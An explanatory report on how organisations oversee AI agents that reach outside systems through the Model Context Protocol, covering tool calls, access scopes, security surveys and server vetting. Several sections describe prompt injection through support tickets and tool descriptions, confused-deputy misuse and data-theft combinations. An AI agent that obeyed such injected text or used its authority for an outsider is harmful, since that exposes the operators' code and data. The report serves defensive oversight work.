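# Oversight of AI agents connected to outside systems through shared protocols

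## How agents reach outside systems through a shared protocol

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, often over many steps. The language model at its centre produces only text, so to look up an order or change a file, the agent needs a connection to the system that holds it. Since late 2024, much of the industry has come to build these connections on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and use outside tools and data.

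People who oversee such agents decide which systems an agent may reach and what it may do there. They also have to stop unwanted actions and later trace what happened. How well they can do this depends a good deal on which program holds the credentials, which program can refuse a request, and what text the model reads through the connection.

### The connector problem

Before MCP, each pairing of an AI application with an outside system needed its own connector, a piece of code that translated between the two. A company with 5 AI applications and 20 systems needed up to 5 × 20 = 100 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each system implements the standard once, for a total of 5 + 20 = 25 implementations. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a security analysis of ways to extend agents, gives the general reduction as M × N to M + N, for M applications and N systems. Adding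 another system then takes one more implementation instead of up to five more connectors. Few companies want every application connected to every system, so the real saving is often smaller than these figures suggest.

The idea for the protocol came from David Soria Parra, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, who was tired of copying code back and forth between Anthropic's chat application and his code editor, according to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?*. He took the problem to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, and they modelled their design on the Language Server Protocol, a standard that already let the makers of code editors avoid writing separate support for every programming language.

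Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, came with a specification, software libraries and ready-made connections to products such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Two of Anthropic's main competitors, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, adopted the protocol in early 2025, according to *A2ABreak* (2026). On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. In *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, Anthropic reported that more than 10,000 public servers were active by then. The same maintainers, who write the specification and the official libraries, continued to run the project after the transfer. The top tier of members that the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced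 that day included Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as the three founders.

### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the AI application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs the model and controls whether a tool call goes ahead. The host contains one or more clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools or data to agents and passes their requests to the system behind it. A tool is an action a server offers, such as searching files or sending mail, together with a plain-language description for the model to read. Agents act through tools, though servers can also supply reference documents and reusable prompt templates.

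At an imaginary firm that sells bookkeeping software, support staff use an agent that reads customer tickets and can edit the firm's code repository, which holds the product's source code. The host is a desktop application on each employee's computer, and it contains two clients. One connects to a ticket server, which the ticketing company runs on its own machines. The other connects to a repository server, which runs on the employee's computer.

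The ticket server is remote and the repository server is local. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, a remote server receives requests over the internet and usually serves many clients at once, whereas a local server is a process on the user's machine and typically serves one. The concern for an overseer is that a remote server's owner can change its behaviour without touching anything the firm controls, and that data has to leave the firm's premises to reach it. A local server keeps the exchange on the user's machine, but it may run with the same access to that machine as the employee, including to files unrelated to the repository.

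Under the design principles on the Model Context Protocol architecture page, only the host has the full conversation, each server receives only the context it needs, and no server can see into another. These principles are meant for the people who build hosts, who follow them unevenly. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance document from the US National Security Agency, warns that clients sometimes share information freely enough to expose it to several servers at once.

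### One tool call, step by step

Suppose an employee types: look at ticket 4127 and fix the fault if you can.

Before the model can act on the ticket, it needs a list of the available tools. The client sends the ticket server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a catalogue. Each entry has a name, a description, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. One entry might be `get_ticket`, with a one-line description and a single input, the ticket number. The server may tailor the catalogue to the permissions that accompany the request, so it can leave out a tool that deletes tickets when an employee may only read them. When the catalogue changes, a server that supports change notices should send one to any client that subscribes to them.

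The host puts these descriptions into the model's context, the text the model works from, next to the employee's request. The model reads both and produces a structured request to call `get_ticket` with the number 4127. No programmer wrote a rule connecting the employee's sentence to that tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant chapter of the current specification, calls this "model-controlled". Whoever writes the descriptions therefore has some influence over what the agent does.

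Nothing has left the host yet, so it can still send the call, refuse it, or ask the employee first. The maintainers advise that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a strong recommendation and MUST a requirement, so this wording leaves host vendors some discretion. In the firmer wording of Model Context Protocol (2025), the overview of the previous version, hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. But the maintainers acknowledge in the same document that the protocol itself cannot enforce this principle. A server cannot tell whether a person approved a call it receives.

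If the host allows the call, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the ticket number. The server checks the input, fetches the ticket from the database behind it and returns the text. Occasionally the server needs something more, such as a missing value or the user's confirmation. It then returns a result identifying what it needs, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The server usually returns errors as text too, so if no ticket has that number, the model can read the error message and try a different one.

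The client passes the result to the host, which adds it to the model's context. That context now contains the customer's words, the employee's request and the tool descriptions, and the model uses all of it to choose the next step. Here it would probably search the repository and then make an edit. Each of those calls goes through the same sequence with the repository server. A single sentence from the employee can easily set off a dozen calls that the employee didn't individually choose.

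Older descriptions of MCP begin with a handshake in which the client and server agreed on a version and opened a session. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that this suited the original setting of one desktop application and one local process. It worked poorly for large remote services, because a client had to keep returning to whichever copy of the server held its session. The maintainers removed both the handshake and the session in July 2026. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a server has to keep information between calls, it returns an identifier, which the model passes back in the next call.

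The same revision helps operators watch or filter traffic. According to the release announcement on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, requests to remote servers now carry the tool's name in a header, the part of a web message that network equipment reads first. A gateway, meaning a checkpoint between hosts and servers that applies an operator's rules and records traffic, can then allow or block a call by tool name without parsing the rest of the message.

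### Tools that read and tools that act

Some tools only read data, as `get_ticket` does, while others, such as one that edits the repository, make changes outside the conversation that somebody may have to undo. Server authors can mark the difference with optional labels, which the specification calls annotations. These indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. Where a label is missing, the default is the cautious assumption that the tool may write, destroy something, be unsafe to repeat, or reach outside parties.

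The labels are non-binding hints from the server's author. A dishonest author can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, as the maintainers pointed out in a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A host should ignore a reassuring label unless it has some other reason to trust the server.

Even a tool honestly labelled read-only can bring back harmful text. In *MCP Colors*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes a scheme by Tim Kellogg that takes this into account. Kellogg colours a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it performs a critical action, one that an attacker should never be able to trigger. An operator can then configure an agent to avoid mixing the colours. In the bookkeeping firm, `get_ticket` is red, since any customer can write a ticket, and the editing tool is blue, but the agent is useful to the support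 staff because it has both.

### Access tokens and scopes

The ticketing company requires proof of permission before it gives a program access to tickets. The proof is usually an access token, a digital credential that lets whoever holds it use an account within set limits. It works much like a hotel key card, which opens certain doors until checkout, no matter who carries it. A token's scope is the list of actions it permits, such as reading tickets but not deleting them. Typically, the employee signs in once with the ticketing company and sees a list of the permissions the application wants. If the employee agrees, the application receives a token, and the employee's password never passes through the agent.

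Scopes matter for oversight because they are enforced outside the model. If the firm's repository token permits only reading, an attempt to edit will fail regardless of the model's input or reasoning. An instruction in the agent's prompt, even a careful one, does not guarantee this.

That protection depends on someone setting narrow limits, which MCP largely doesn't require. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and the NSA found that many implementations don't even check who is calling. The agency also described users giving the GitHub server blanket access, which let its tools read and write to all of their repositories, public and private. Some local servers don't need a token because they already run with the user's access to the computer.

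### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one run of text. It has learned to follow instructions, but it cannot reliably tell which passages come from someone entitled to give them. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. In the bookkeeping firm, a stranger could open a ticket that hides a request to alter the code inside an ordinary complaint, and the model might act on that request as though the employee had made it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) lists support tickets as an example, along with email and issue trackers. All of them contain text from people outside the organisation, and the agent's job is to read it. Tool descriptions can also carry injected text, which is called tool poisoning.

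The structure of MCP gives some protection here. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* says the protocol partly separates data from instructions, because the model has to act through defined operations with defined inputs and cannot simply do whatever a piece of text proposes. For example, if the repository server has no tool for deleting a repository, no ticket can cause a deletion through that server. But the protocol restricts the form of a call, not its purpose, so an edit that a stranger asked for fits the schema as well as one that the employee wanted.

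Combining servers increases the risk. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The firm's agent already has the first two, through the repository and the tickets, and a tool for replying to customers would add the third. The ticketing company and the repository server's developer may each have built a sound product, but neither could see the danger by looking only at its own. The maintainers accept this reasoning in their March post and treat risk as a property of the whole session, since the same tool can be harmless in one set and dangerous in another.

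Security engineers would call the agent a confused deputy, an older term for a program with legitimate authority that someone else induces to use that authority for them. The stranger who wrote the ticket cannot edit the firm's code, but the agent can, and the repository accepts its edit because the token is valid and the scope covers the change. The checks establish which account is acting but cannot establish whose wishes the action serves, so the stranger does not need to steal a password.

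Prompt injection is only one way to produce a confused deputy. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance applies the term to a problem with some MCP servers that act as proxies between clients and another company's service. Under certain configurations, a malicious client can exploit a user's earlier consent and use the proxy to gain access the user never approved. Even a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection would not prevent this, so the fix has to be in how the proxy handles consent.

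### The parties involved

Five groups of people have some control over what the bookkeeping firm's agent can do.

| Party | What they do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Write the specification and the official software libraries | The MCP project, under the Agentic AI Foundation |
| Host vendor | Supplies the AI application | The company that makes the desktop application |
| Server vendor | Supplies a server | The ticketing company; the author of the repository server |
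| Operator | Deploys an agent or runs a server, and sets its configuration | The bookkeeping firm; for the ticket server, the ticketing company |
| User | Gives the agent its task | The support employee |

One organisation often fills several of these roles. Anthropic wrote the first specification, makes a host and published some of the earliest servers. If the bookkeeping firm wrote its own repository server, it would be that server's author as well as its operator. A person who installs a server on a home computer is both its operator and its user. The table does not include customers who write tickets, although their text reaches the model whenever the agent opens one.

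### Agent2Agent

MCP connects an agent to tools, while a second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to one another. Google launched A2A in April 2025, its first stable version followed in March 2026, and in August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). An agent that supports A2A publishes an agent card, which lists its abilities and address. Any other agent that finds the card can send that agent a task without a person arranging it.

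An MCP tool call is usually one request and one answer, with inputs that the server defined in advance. An A2A exchange may run for a long time and go back and forth. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* gives the example of a car repair shop that uses both. A mechanic agent uses MCP to run the diagnostic scanner and raise the lift, and A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether a part is in stock. The two protocols' uses can overlap, since an agent with a narrow, well-defined skill could also offer it to others through MCP.

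The main difference for an overseer is how much of the work is visible. If the bookkeeping firm's agent passed a billing question to a payment company's agent, the firm would see only the task it sent and the answer it received. The other agent might call a dozen tools of its own in between. The firm's host could not refuse those calls, because they would go through the payment company's host.

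## How use outran security rules and tools

In May 2026 the NSA wrote that MCP's spread "has outpaced the development of its security model". Testing that claim requires data on how fast people adopted the protocol and how well they protected it. Anthropic and the maintainers publish download totals every few months, but nobody keeps a running total of protected servers. Researchers have surveyed protection only a handful of times, and each team used its own method on its own set of servers.

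### Downloads of the official libraries

The most common measure of MCP's growth is monthly downloads of the official software libraries that developers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic put the figure at more than 97 million on 9 December 2025, and the maintainers put it at close to 500 million on the Model Context Protocol blog on 28 July 2026. Anthropic counted only the Python and TypeScript libraries, while the July total also includes Go and C#, so the fivefold difference is not a like-for-like measure of growth. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day as the maintainers' post, gives a lower figure of over 400 million, a fourfold increase since the start of the year.

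Growth seems to have been uneven. Digital Applied's *MCP Dev Summit 2026 Readout* (2026), a digital agency's write-up of a conference, gives 110 million downloads for April. If that is right, the total barely rose between December and April and then roughly quadrupled by late July. None of these sources explains the jump. Many new users could have caused it, or one popular product that downloads the library every time it starts.

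Public package stores count a download each time a computer fetches a copy of the library. Many software teams test their code on a fresh virtual machine after every change, and each machine may fetch the library again, so a single developer can produce hundreds of downloads a week. But a company that keeps its own copy may download the library once for thousands of employees, and a remote server that handles a million calls a day may have needed only one download when its operator set it up. The totals are good evidence that use grew quickly, but they don't show how many people or companies use the library or how many deployments it has.

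Anthropic says that millions of people a day use the MCP servers in its directory for the Claude applications. The directory listed just over 75 servers in December 2025 and more than 950 in July 2026. Anthropic, which sells Claude, doesn't explain how it counts users. Still, a remote server in the directory can reach a very large number of people while adding almost nothing to download totals.

### What counts as a server

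Counts of MCP servers vary even more, mostly because "server" has two meanings. Some researchers count published servers, which are programs that anyone can download and run. Others count running servers that answer requests over the open internet. One published server may run on ten thousand laptops or on none, and a company can run a server that it never publishes.

Catalogues of published servers contain many unusable or duplicate entries. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, collected 17,972 records from GitHub and four marketplaces in mid-2025 and kept little more than half after removing dead links, duplicates and entries without tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, started with 73,338 possible servers and kept about a quarter. The public MCP registry held 84,241 records on 28 August 2026, according to *MCP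 Registry Census*, but each record is one version of a server, and a single server accounted for 1,175 of them. Nearly nine in ten of the registry's publishers had only one server there.

Running servers are harder to find, because they have no fixed place on the internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines, began looking for MCP services only on 24 April 2026. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services on 28 April and over 21,000 on 6 May. Much of the rise probably came from the scanner finding services that were already there. Many services were also copies, with 43% of those in the April count offering exactly the same tools as at least one other.

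Academic teams tend to apply a stricter test. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 28,715 candidate addresses from two internet search engines and kept only those that answered an MCP handshake correctly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) applied a similar test to fewer candidates and got the lowest count of all.

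| Source | Period | Count | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zha and colleagues | April to July 2025 | 10,121 | Distinct published servers with tools |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | Over 10,000 | "Active public" servers, with no method given |
| Stein | To February 2026 | 19,388 | Published servers with clearly described tools |
| *MCP Registry Census* | August 2026 | 25,423 | Distinct servers in the public registry |
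| Censys | May 2026 | Over 21,000 | Services that answer on the open internet |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | Live remote servers that passed a handshake test |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 | Live remote servers that passed a handshake test |

Internet scans cannot detect local servers on laptops or servers inside companies' private networks. These may well be the majority of servers, and they include many that an overseer has to worry about.

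### From reading to acting

The kind of tool matters as much for oversight as the number of tools. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 and had a language model sort them into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the conversation, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen human reviewers checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

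Only 36% of the published tools were action tools, but people download some servers far more than others. Stein weighted the tools by downloads and found that the share of action tools rose from 27% at the start of the period to 65% at the end. Much of the rise came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer.

Weighting by downloads has some weaknesses. Stein could find download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The method also treats each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, so someone who installs a server with three reading tools and seven writing tools but only reads still adds seven uses to the action count. Downloads were low in the early months, at about 80,000 in January 2025 compared with 14 million in February 2026, so a few popular packages could have set the starting level. Remote servers need no download, so the data leave out most people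 who add a ready-made connector to a chat application. Stein suggests that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

The rise in the action share is more certain than its size. Among servers from registered companies, the share rose even further, from 21% to 71%. The number of servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

General-purpose tools, which work in open-ended settings such as the web, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads included the ability to act. This makes oversight harder because the uses and risks of a general-purpose tool are less obvious than those of a tool that, for example, transfers cryptocurrency. A tool that controls a browser can do almost anything a person can do on a website, so a rule that allows or forbids it applies to harmful and harmless uses alike.

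Servers are also becoming easier to build. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers from January 2025 and 62% of those from February 2026. When an agent can write a server in an afternoon, human review is likely to fall further behind.

### The internet survey of July 2026

One independent security researcher, Padilla, carried out the most detailed survey of protection so far. Padilla gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, including package stores, server directories and internet scanners, and sent each one a handshake to see whether an MCP server replied. Four runs between 15 and 24 July confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers. Of these 972 sightings, 332 were repeats, leaving 640 distinct servers. A second program then tested 414 of them for security flaws. The other 226 had rejected every probe, replied in an unusable format or gone offline.

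Padilla opens with Censys's May count of over 21,000 detectable servers. The 640 confirmed servers are about 3% of that number, and the 414 audited servers are about 2%. Neither group is a random sample, because a server had to leave a trace in one of the eleven sources to be included.

Of the 414 audited servers, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, the standard sign-in and permission system for issuing access tokens. A server without OAuth can still require a fixed token, such as a password or key. Padilla recorded fully open servers in only one run, in which 106 of 464 (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. Elsewhere the paper treats the 91.8% as a rate of "unauthenticated" servers, although the count shows only that they lacked OAuth. Padilla adds that the fixed tokens were often predictable or empty, so some of the servers that required one were open in practice.

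A more serious problem is that Padilla tested only servers that could be reached without logging in. The group of 414 therefore excluded any server that required OAuth before responding to any request, which biases estimates of how many servers require authentication.

Zhou and colleagues did include servers that require a login. Of 7,973 live servers, 30% used OAuth, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 41% required no authentication. The roughly 70% without OAuth is a better estimate for remote servers in general than 91.8%. However, Zhou and colleagues found a larger share of fully open servers than Padilla did, 41% compared with 23%. Different tests may explain this gap. Zhou and colleagues appear to have judged mostly from the reply to the handshake, while Padilla looked at tool calls, and a server can accept a handshake from anyone but still require a key to use its tools.

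Some public servers don't need a login because they offer only what anyone could get from a website, such as weather data or searches of public documentation. In a random sample of the open servers, Zhou and colleagues found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Censys listed 69 services called "weather", but also 1,056 that offered database queries and 687 that offered control of the underlying system, for example by running commands. It inferred these capabilities from the names of the tools and never tried them. Censys suspects that at least one alarming example was a decoy set up to attract attackers.

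Padilla's audit turned up 68 reportable vulnerabilities. One was in a document-search tool that passed a user's text unchecked into a database query, and another was in a tool for fetching web pages that could also reach the cloud provider's internal service for credentials. Their developers have since fixed both. By the time of the paper, 19 of the 68 were public and Padilla was withholding the other 49 to give developers time to fix them. One server can have several flaws, so finding 68 vulnerabilities across 414 servers doesn't mean that 16% of servers are vulnerable. The automated tests had flagged many more problems, including 38 servers where an outsider might be able to run commands. Padilla checked the serious findings alone and hasn't yet measured how often the tests raise false alarms.

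The last headline figure, that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, is based on the 464 servers from 21 July, not the full 640. Of those 464, 193 no longer answered three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online and take them down again without any security review. That may be right, but a server's disappearance doesn't show that nobody reviewed it. The scanner's reach also varied. Its third run confirmed more than three times as many servers as the second, from only 13% more candidates, and a server that was slow to reply or had moved to a new address would count as gone. The rate was lower among the 41 servers that Padilla rated most dangerous, of which nine (22%) had disappeared.

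### Protection inside the host

Surveys of servers don't cover the checks that hosts apply. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined the code of 1,723 open-source hosts on GitHub. They found that 91% log at least part of what happens during a tool call, and 77% let someone switch individual servers or tools on and off. Only 37% wait for a person's approval before a tool runs, although the protocol's maintainers recommend that a person should always be able to refuse. Each application counts equally in these percentages, however many people use it, so a small hobby project weighs as much as a popular code editor. The percentages also exclude commercial hosts whose code isn't public.

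### The NSA's diagnosis

According to the NSA, the gap arose because Anthropic released MCP with a flexible, loosely specified design, much as the designers of early web protocols had done. This left developers free to decide how much protection to build. They can leave out access control, and they can let a server gain new abilities after the user has approved it, without asking the user again. The protocol recommends that tokens expire but doesn't require it, and it leaves the details of logging to each developer.

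The NSA doesn't think operators can fix these problems one at a time. An agent passes information from one tool to the next and tends to assume it is valid, so a small error can grow into a serious one later. The agency concludes that the security of an MCP system depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It still recommends that organisations adopt MCP with caution rather than avoid it.

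The NSA gives no counts of its own. It relies on the specification, published research and demonstrations, including some on servers that researchers made vulnerable on purpose. Such demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how common it is. The surveys supply some of the missing numbers. Zhou and colleagues found that protection for logins varies widely between products, and Majeed and colleagues found the same for approvals, as one would expect if protection is left to each developer.

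Padilla's more specific history fits with this. MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer, where the operating system already keeps other people out. Remote servers came into wide use later, but the software for setting them up did not require a login by default. A developer who follows the quickest route can therefore end up with a server open to the whole internet.

### When guidance and tools arrived

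| Date | Use | Rules, guidance and tools |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP | The specification has no login requirements for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopt MCP in the early part of the year | The maintainers add rules based on OAuth |
| September 2025 | | The maintainers open a preview of the official registry |
| December 2025 | About 97 million library downloads a month | |
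| By May 2026 | Over 21,000 services on the open internet | CoSAI and the NSA have published guidance, and several scanners are available |
| July 2026 | Close to 500 million library downloads a month | The maintainers tighten the authorization rules and make traffic easier for gateways to filter |

The first rules on logins came four months after the release, which is fairly quick for a new standard. Outside guidance took longer. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its ranking of web security flaws, began an MCP Top 10 in 2025. (Padilla's ten categories of MCP vulnerabilities are a separate list.) The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group within the standards body OASIS, published a paper on MCP security in 2026. The NSA released its guidance in May of that year, when the protocol was 18 months old and the libraries had around 100 million downloads a month.

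By May 2026, operators had many tools for finding badly configured servers on their networks, but fewer dependable ways to inspect what passed between a host and a server. The NSA wrote of "a plethora" of scanners and named four: MCP Scanner, Ramparts, CyberMCP and Proximity. It called gateways that can parse MCP traffic limited and still maturing, and advised particular caution when they handle sensitive data.

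Having many scanners gives little protection if their reports are unreliable. Zha and colleagues ran three existing scanners on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce each problem they reported. They confirmed 27 of 141 reports from Semgrep, a general code scanner, and 70 of 191 from Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. Cisco's mcp-scanner made two reports, both wrong. Zha and colleagues were presenting a rival tool, and some reports they couldn't confirm may describe real flaws that appear only in a particular setup. But Oliveira and Fiser found a similar problem in *Hunt Them All*, a study by the security company Trend Micro of over 19,000 server repositories. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that AI had flagged turned out to be exploitable. An operator who runs such a scanner still needs someone skilled to check its long list of reports, and any estimate of danger based on raw scanner counts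 is likely to be far too high.

### The comparison with older protocols

One could reasonably reply that MCP is following a normal course. Many early internet protocols had weak security or none, people used them anyway, and protection improved once the risks became clear. On this view, a gap after two years is weak evidence of how secure MCP will eventually be.

The history of FTP, a file transfer protocol from the early 1970s that in its basic form sends passwords unencrypted, offers some support for this. The number of internet hosts running it fell about 40% in two years, from more than 10.1 million in 2024 to about 5.9 million in April 2026, according to Censys figures in VPN Central's *Nearly 6 million internet-facing FTP servers remain exposed in 2026, Censys warns*. Old systems still disappear slowly, as that many hosts remain half a century after the protocol appeared. The drop also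 counts only hosts that stopped offering FTP, so it doesn't show how many made it secure.

The database programs Elasticsearch and Redis originally accepted connections from anyone unless the operator changed the settings, and securing them took a large clean-up across many organisations. Padilla concludes from this that optional protection isn't enough when a single command can put a server online, and recommends that MCP's libraries require a login unless the developer turns it off.

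MCP's maintainers have strengthened its authorization requirements several times since March 2025. In November 2026 they announced on the Model Context Protocol blog that new versions of the specification will appear every March and September, starting on 30 March 2027. Fixed dates should help developers of hosts and gateways plan for changes, but a security proposal that misses one release may have to wait six months for the next. Older features that the maintainers retired in July will keep working for at least a year.

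It is much harder to tell whether the servers people run have become safer. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers on the internet with no authorization controls. A study by Zhou and colleagues, published five months later, found 3,233 without authentication. The number of open servers may have tripled, or the second team may have searched more widely. Nor does the difference between the 30% of servers with OAuth in that study and the 8% in Padilla's show that security is getting worse. Nobody has yet repeated one of these surveys with the same method, which would be needed to show a trend.

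Such a survey would also need to check how well servers implement OAuth, not just whether they have it. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each handled sign-in or permissions.

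## Listing servers, vetting them and noticing changes

Oversight of connected agents begins with a list of the servers they use. An operator who doesn't know a server exists can't limit its permissions, read its records or switch it off. The NSA advises organisations to keep an inventory of every MCP agent and tool they run, with its version, history of fixes and known security problems, so that they can respond quickly when someone discloses a flaw. Microsoft, describing how it governs MCP internally, adds to this list a named owner, the data the server touches, the scopes it requests and a record of its approval.

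For the bookkeeping firm, the two entries might look like this:

| | Ticket server | Repository server |
|---|---|---|
| Owner in the firm | Head of support | Lead developer |
| Source | The ticketing company | An outside developer |
| Where it runs | The ticketing company's machines | Each employee's computer |
| Version | None that the firm controls; web address and date of last check | Exact release number |
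| Data reached | Customer tickets | Source code, and possibly other files on the computer |
| Permissions | Read tickets | Read and edit code |

The version row matters most later on, because the firm can choose a release only for the repository server.

### Finding servers that nobody registered

Staff can add a server without asking anyone. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes the usual route: a user finds a server in a public registry and adds a few lines to the host's configuration file. Those lines contain the command that starts a local server or the web address of a remote one. Koi, a security company, argues that servers installed this way don't appear in companies' inventories and escape the checks that other suppliers go through. Koi has an interest in saying this because it sells a product that blocks unapproved packages,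 but nothing in the installation route would alert an employer.

The NSA recommends regular scans of the organisation's own network to find such servers. The scans should look for servers that require no login, have known flaws, lack approval or have unexpected connections to the internet. A server can move from one port (a numbered channel for network connections) to another, so the agency suggests comparing each scan with the one before. Padilla found that 41.6% of one group of internet-facing servers had gone within three days, which is another reason not to rely on a single scan.

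Like scans of the internet, these scans miss most local servers, because a local server typically exchanges messages directly with the host on the same computer. The bookkeeping firm would have to check the computers themselves to find the copies of its repository server.

### Microsoft's inventory

Microsoft plans to combine several sources into one catalogue of servers. Monitoring software on laptops should detect servers that developers run there, and code editors should show which servers their users have configured. Code repositories show new servers before anyone releases them, and the company's gateway and registries show which servers are approved. Microsoft cross-references these records, ranks servers by the data and permissions involved, and retires entries for servers it hasn't seen for some time.

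An employee who connects to an unapproved server gets a reminder and a link for registering it. The owner then declares what the server does, which data it touches, how callers prove their identity and where it runs. Reviewers compare the server's files with that declaration and look for outdated components or passwords left in the code. They also connect to the server as a client would, to compare its tool descriptions with the declared ones and to test for prompt injection. The server enters the catalogue only after separate security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews.

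Parts of this system don't exist yet. Microsoft calls detection on laptops its "goal state" and says it is still "working toward" automatic notices about unknown servers. It writes that there are "no direct calls and no blind spots", but it only recommends that remote servers sit behind its gateway. It reports faster reviews and fewer unregistered servers but gives no figures for either. Microsoft also sells tools for governing agents, so it has an interest in presenting the system favorably. Its account is better evidence of what a large operator thinks it needs than of what works. Few smaller operators could staff three reviews for every server.

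### Choosing what to admit

Operators often choose between an official server and a third party's. "Official" may mean that the server comes from the company whose system it reaches, or that MCP's maintainers published it as a reference example. Neither guarantees continued support. The NSA notes that the maintainers' documentation lists many popular servers that no longer have active maintainers, including some that reach file systems and control web browsers. It advises organisations to choose supported projects where possible and to give server code their strictest audit.

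A malicious server package can imitate a trusted name or appear under the real one. OSV, a public database of flawed and malicious open-source software, has a June 2026 entry, *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), for a package whose name imitated that of the official server for Postgres, a widely used database. According to the entry, installing the package was enough to run code that sent out the computer's name. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists as malicious three versions of a server package under the name of Postman, a company that makes tools for developers, and an operator who checked only the publisher's name would have accepted all three.

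Operators can also choose between running a server locally and using one that its vendor runs. The NSA prefers a local server for private data because it reduces the risk of a leak. A local server also lets the operator decide when to update, but it often has the same access to the computer as the employee who uses it.

The operator can let staff choose servers from an open registry or restrict them to an internal approved list. The NSA suggests using registry software to enrol servers on such a list and offer them inside the organisation. Somebody then has to review every request, and slow reviews give staff a reason to bypass the list.

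Popularity is a poor guide for a reviewer who can't read a server's code. For *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of the official registry, Kraishan (2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and compared the results with their GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks. The correlation between stars and the number of problems was practically zero. The most popular tenth of servers did somewhat better, as 7.5% of them had a serious finding, compared with 18.6% of the second least popular tenth, which did worst.

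Kraishan's results partly support the NSA's advice on maintained projects. Servers whose authors had formally archived them had about 1.5 times the odds of a serious finding, after accounting for size, age and popularity. Among the rest, recent activity made no measurable difference. An active project may still be the better choice, since someone is there to fix the next flaw. A deprecated connection method was a more useful warning sign. Of the 308 servers that still offered it, 44% had a serious finding, compared with 12% of those that used its replacement.

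### What a registry listing vouches for

A listing in the official registry helps identify who published a server. According to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), each name begins with a GitHub account or a web domain, and the registry checks that the publisher controls it. About 72% of names use a GitHub account. If the bookkeeping firm finds a ticket server under the ticketing company's domain, it has fairly good evidence that the company, or at least someone who controls its domain, listed it.

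A registry entry contains a description of at most 100 characters, a version number, and details of where to download or reach the server. It guarantees nothing about the code or what the tools do. Kraishan collected all 72,606 version records in the registry and found that none contained tool definitions, because the registry has no place for them. A reviewer who reads only the entry therefore sees none of the tool descriptions that the model will read.

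Other registries offer weaker assurance. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) covered six marketplaces and found them inflated by low-value entries. Li and Gao gathered 67,057 entries in June and July 2025 from six registries, including npm, the main public store for JavaScript packages. Four of the six merely link to code hosted elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub. Across those four, 1,379 links were dead. In 212 of those cases, the author had deleted the GitHub account, so a stranger could register the same account name and put a different server at the listed address. Another 304 entries were open to a similar takeover because the author had renamed an account. Li and Gao did not look for cases in which anyone had carried out such a takeover.

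They also found nine GitHub tokens in the setup examples on one registry, mcp.so, where server authors had apparently pasted their own credentials by mistake. Five still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied one could have altered that author's servers, and the registry listing would have looked the same.

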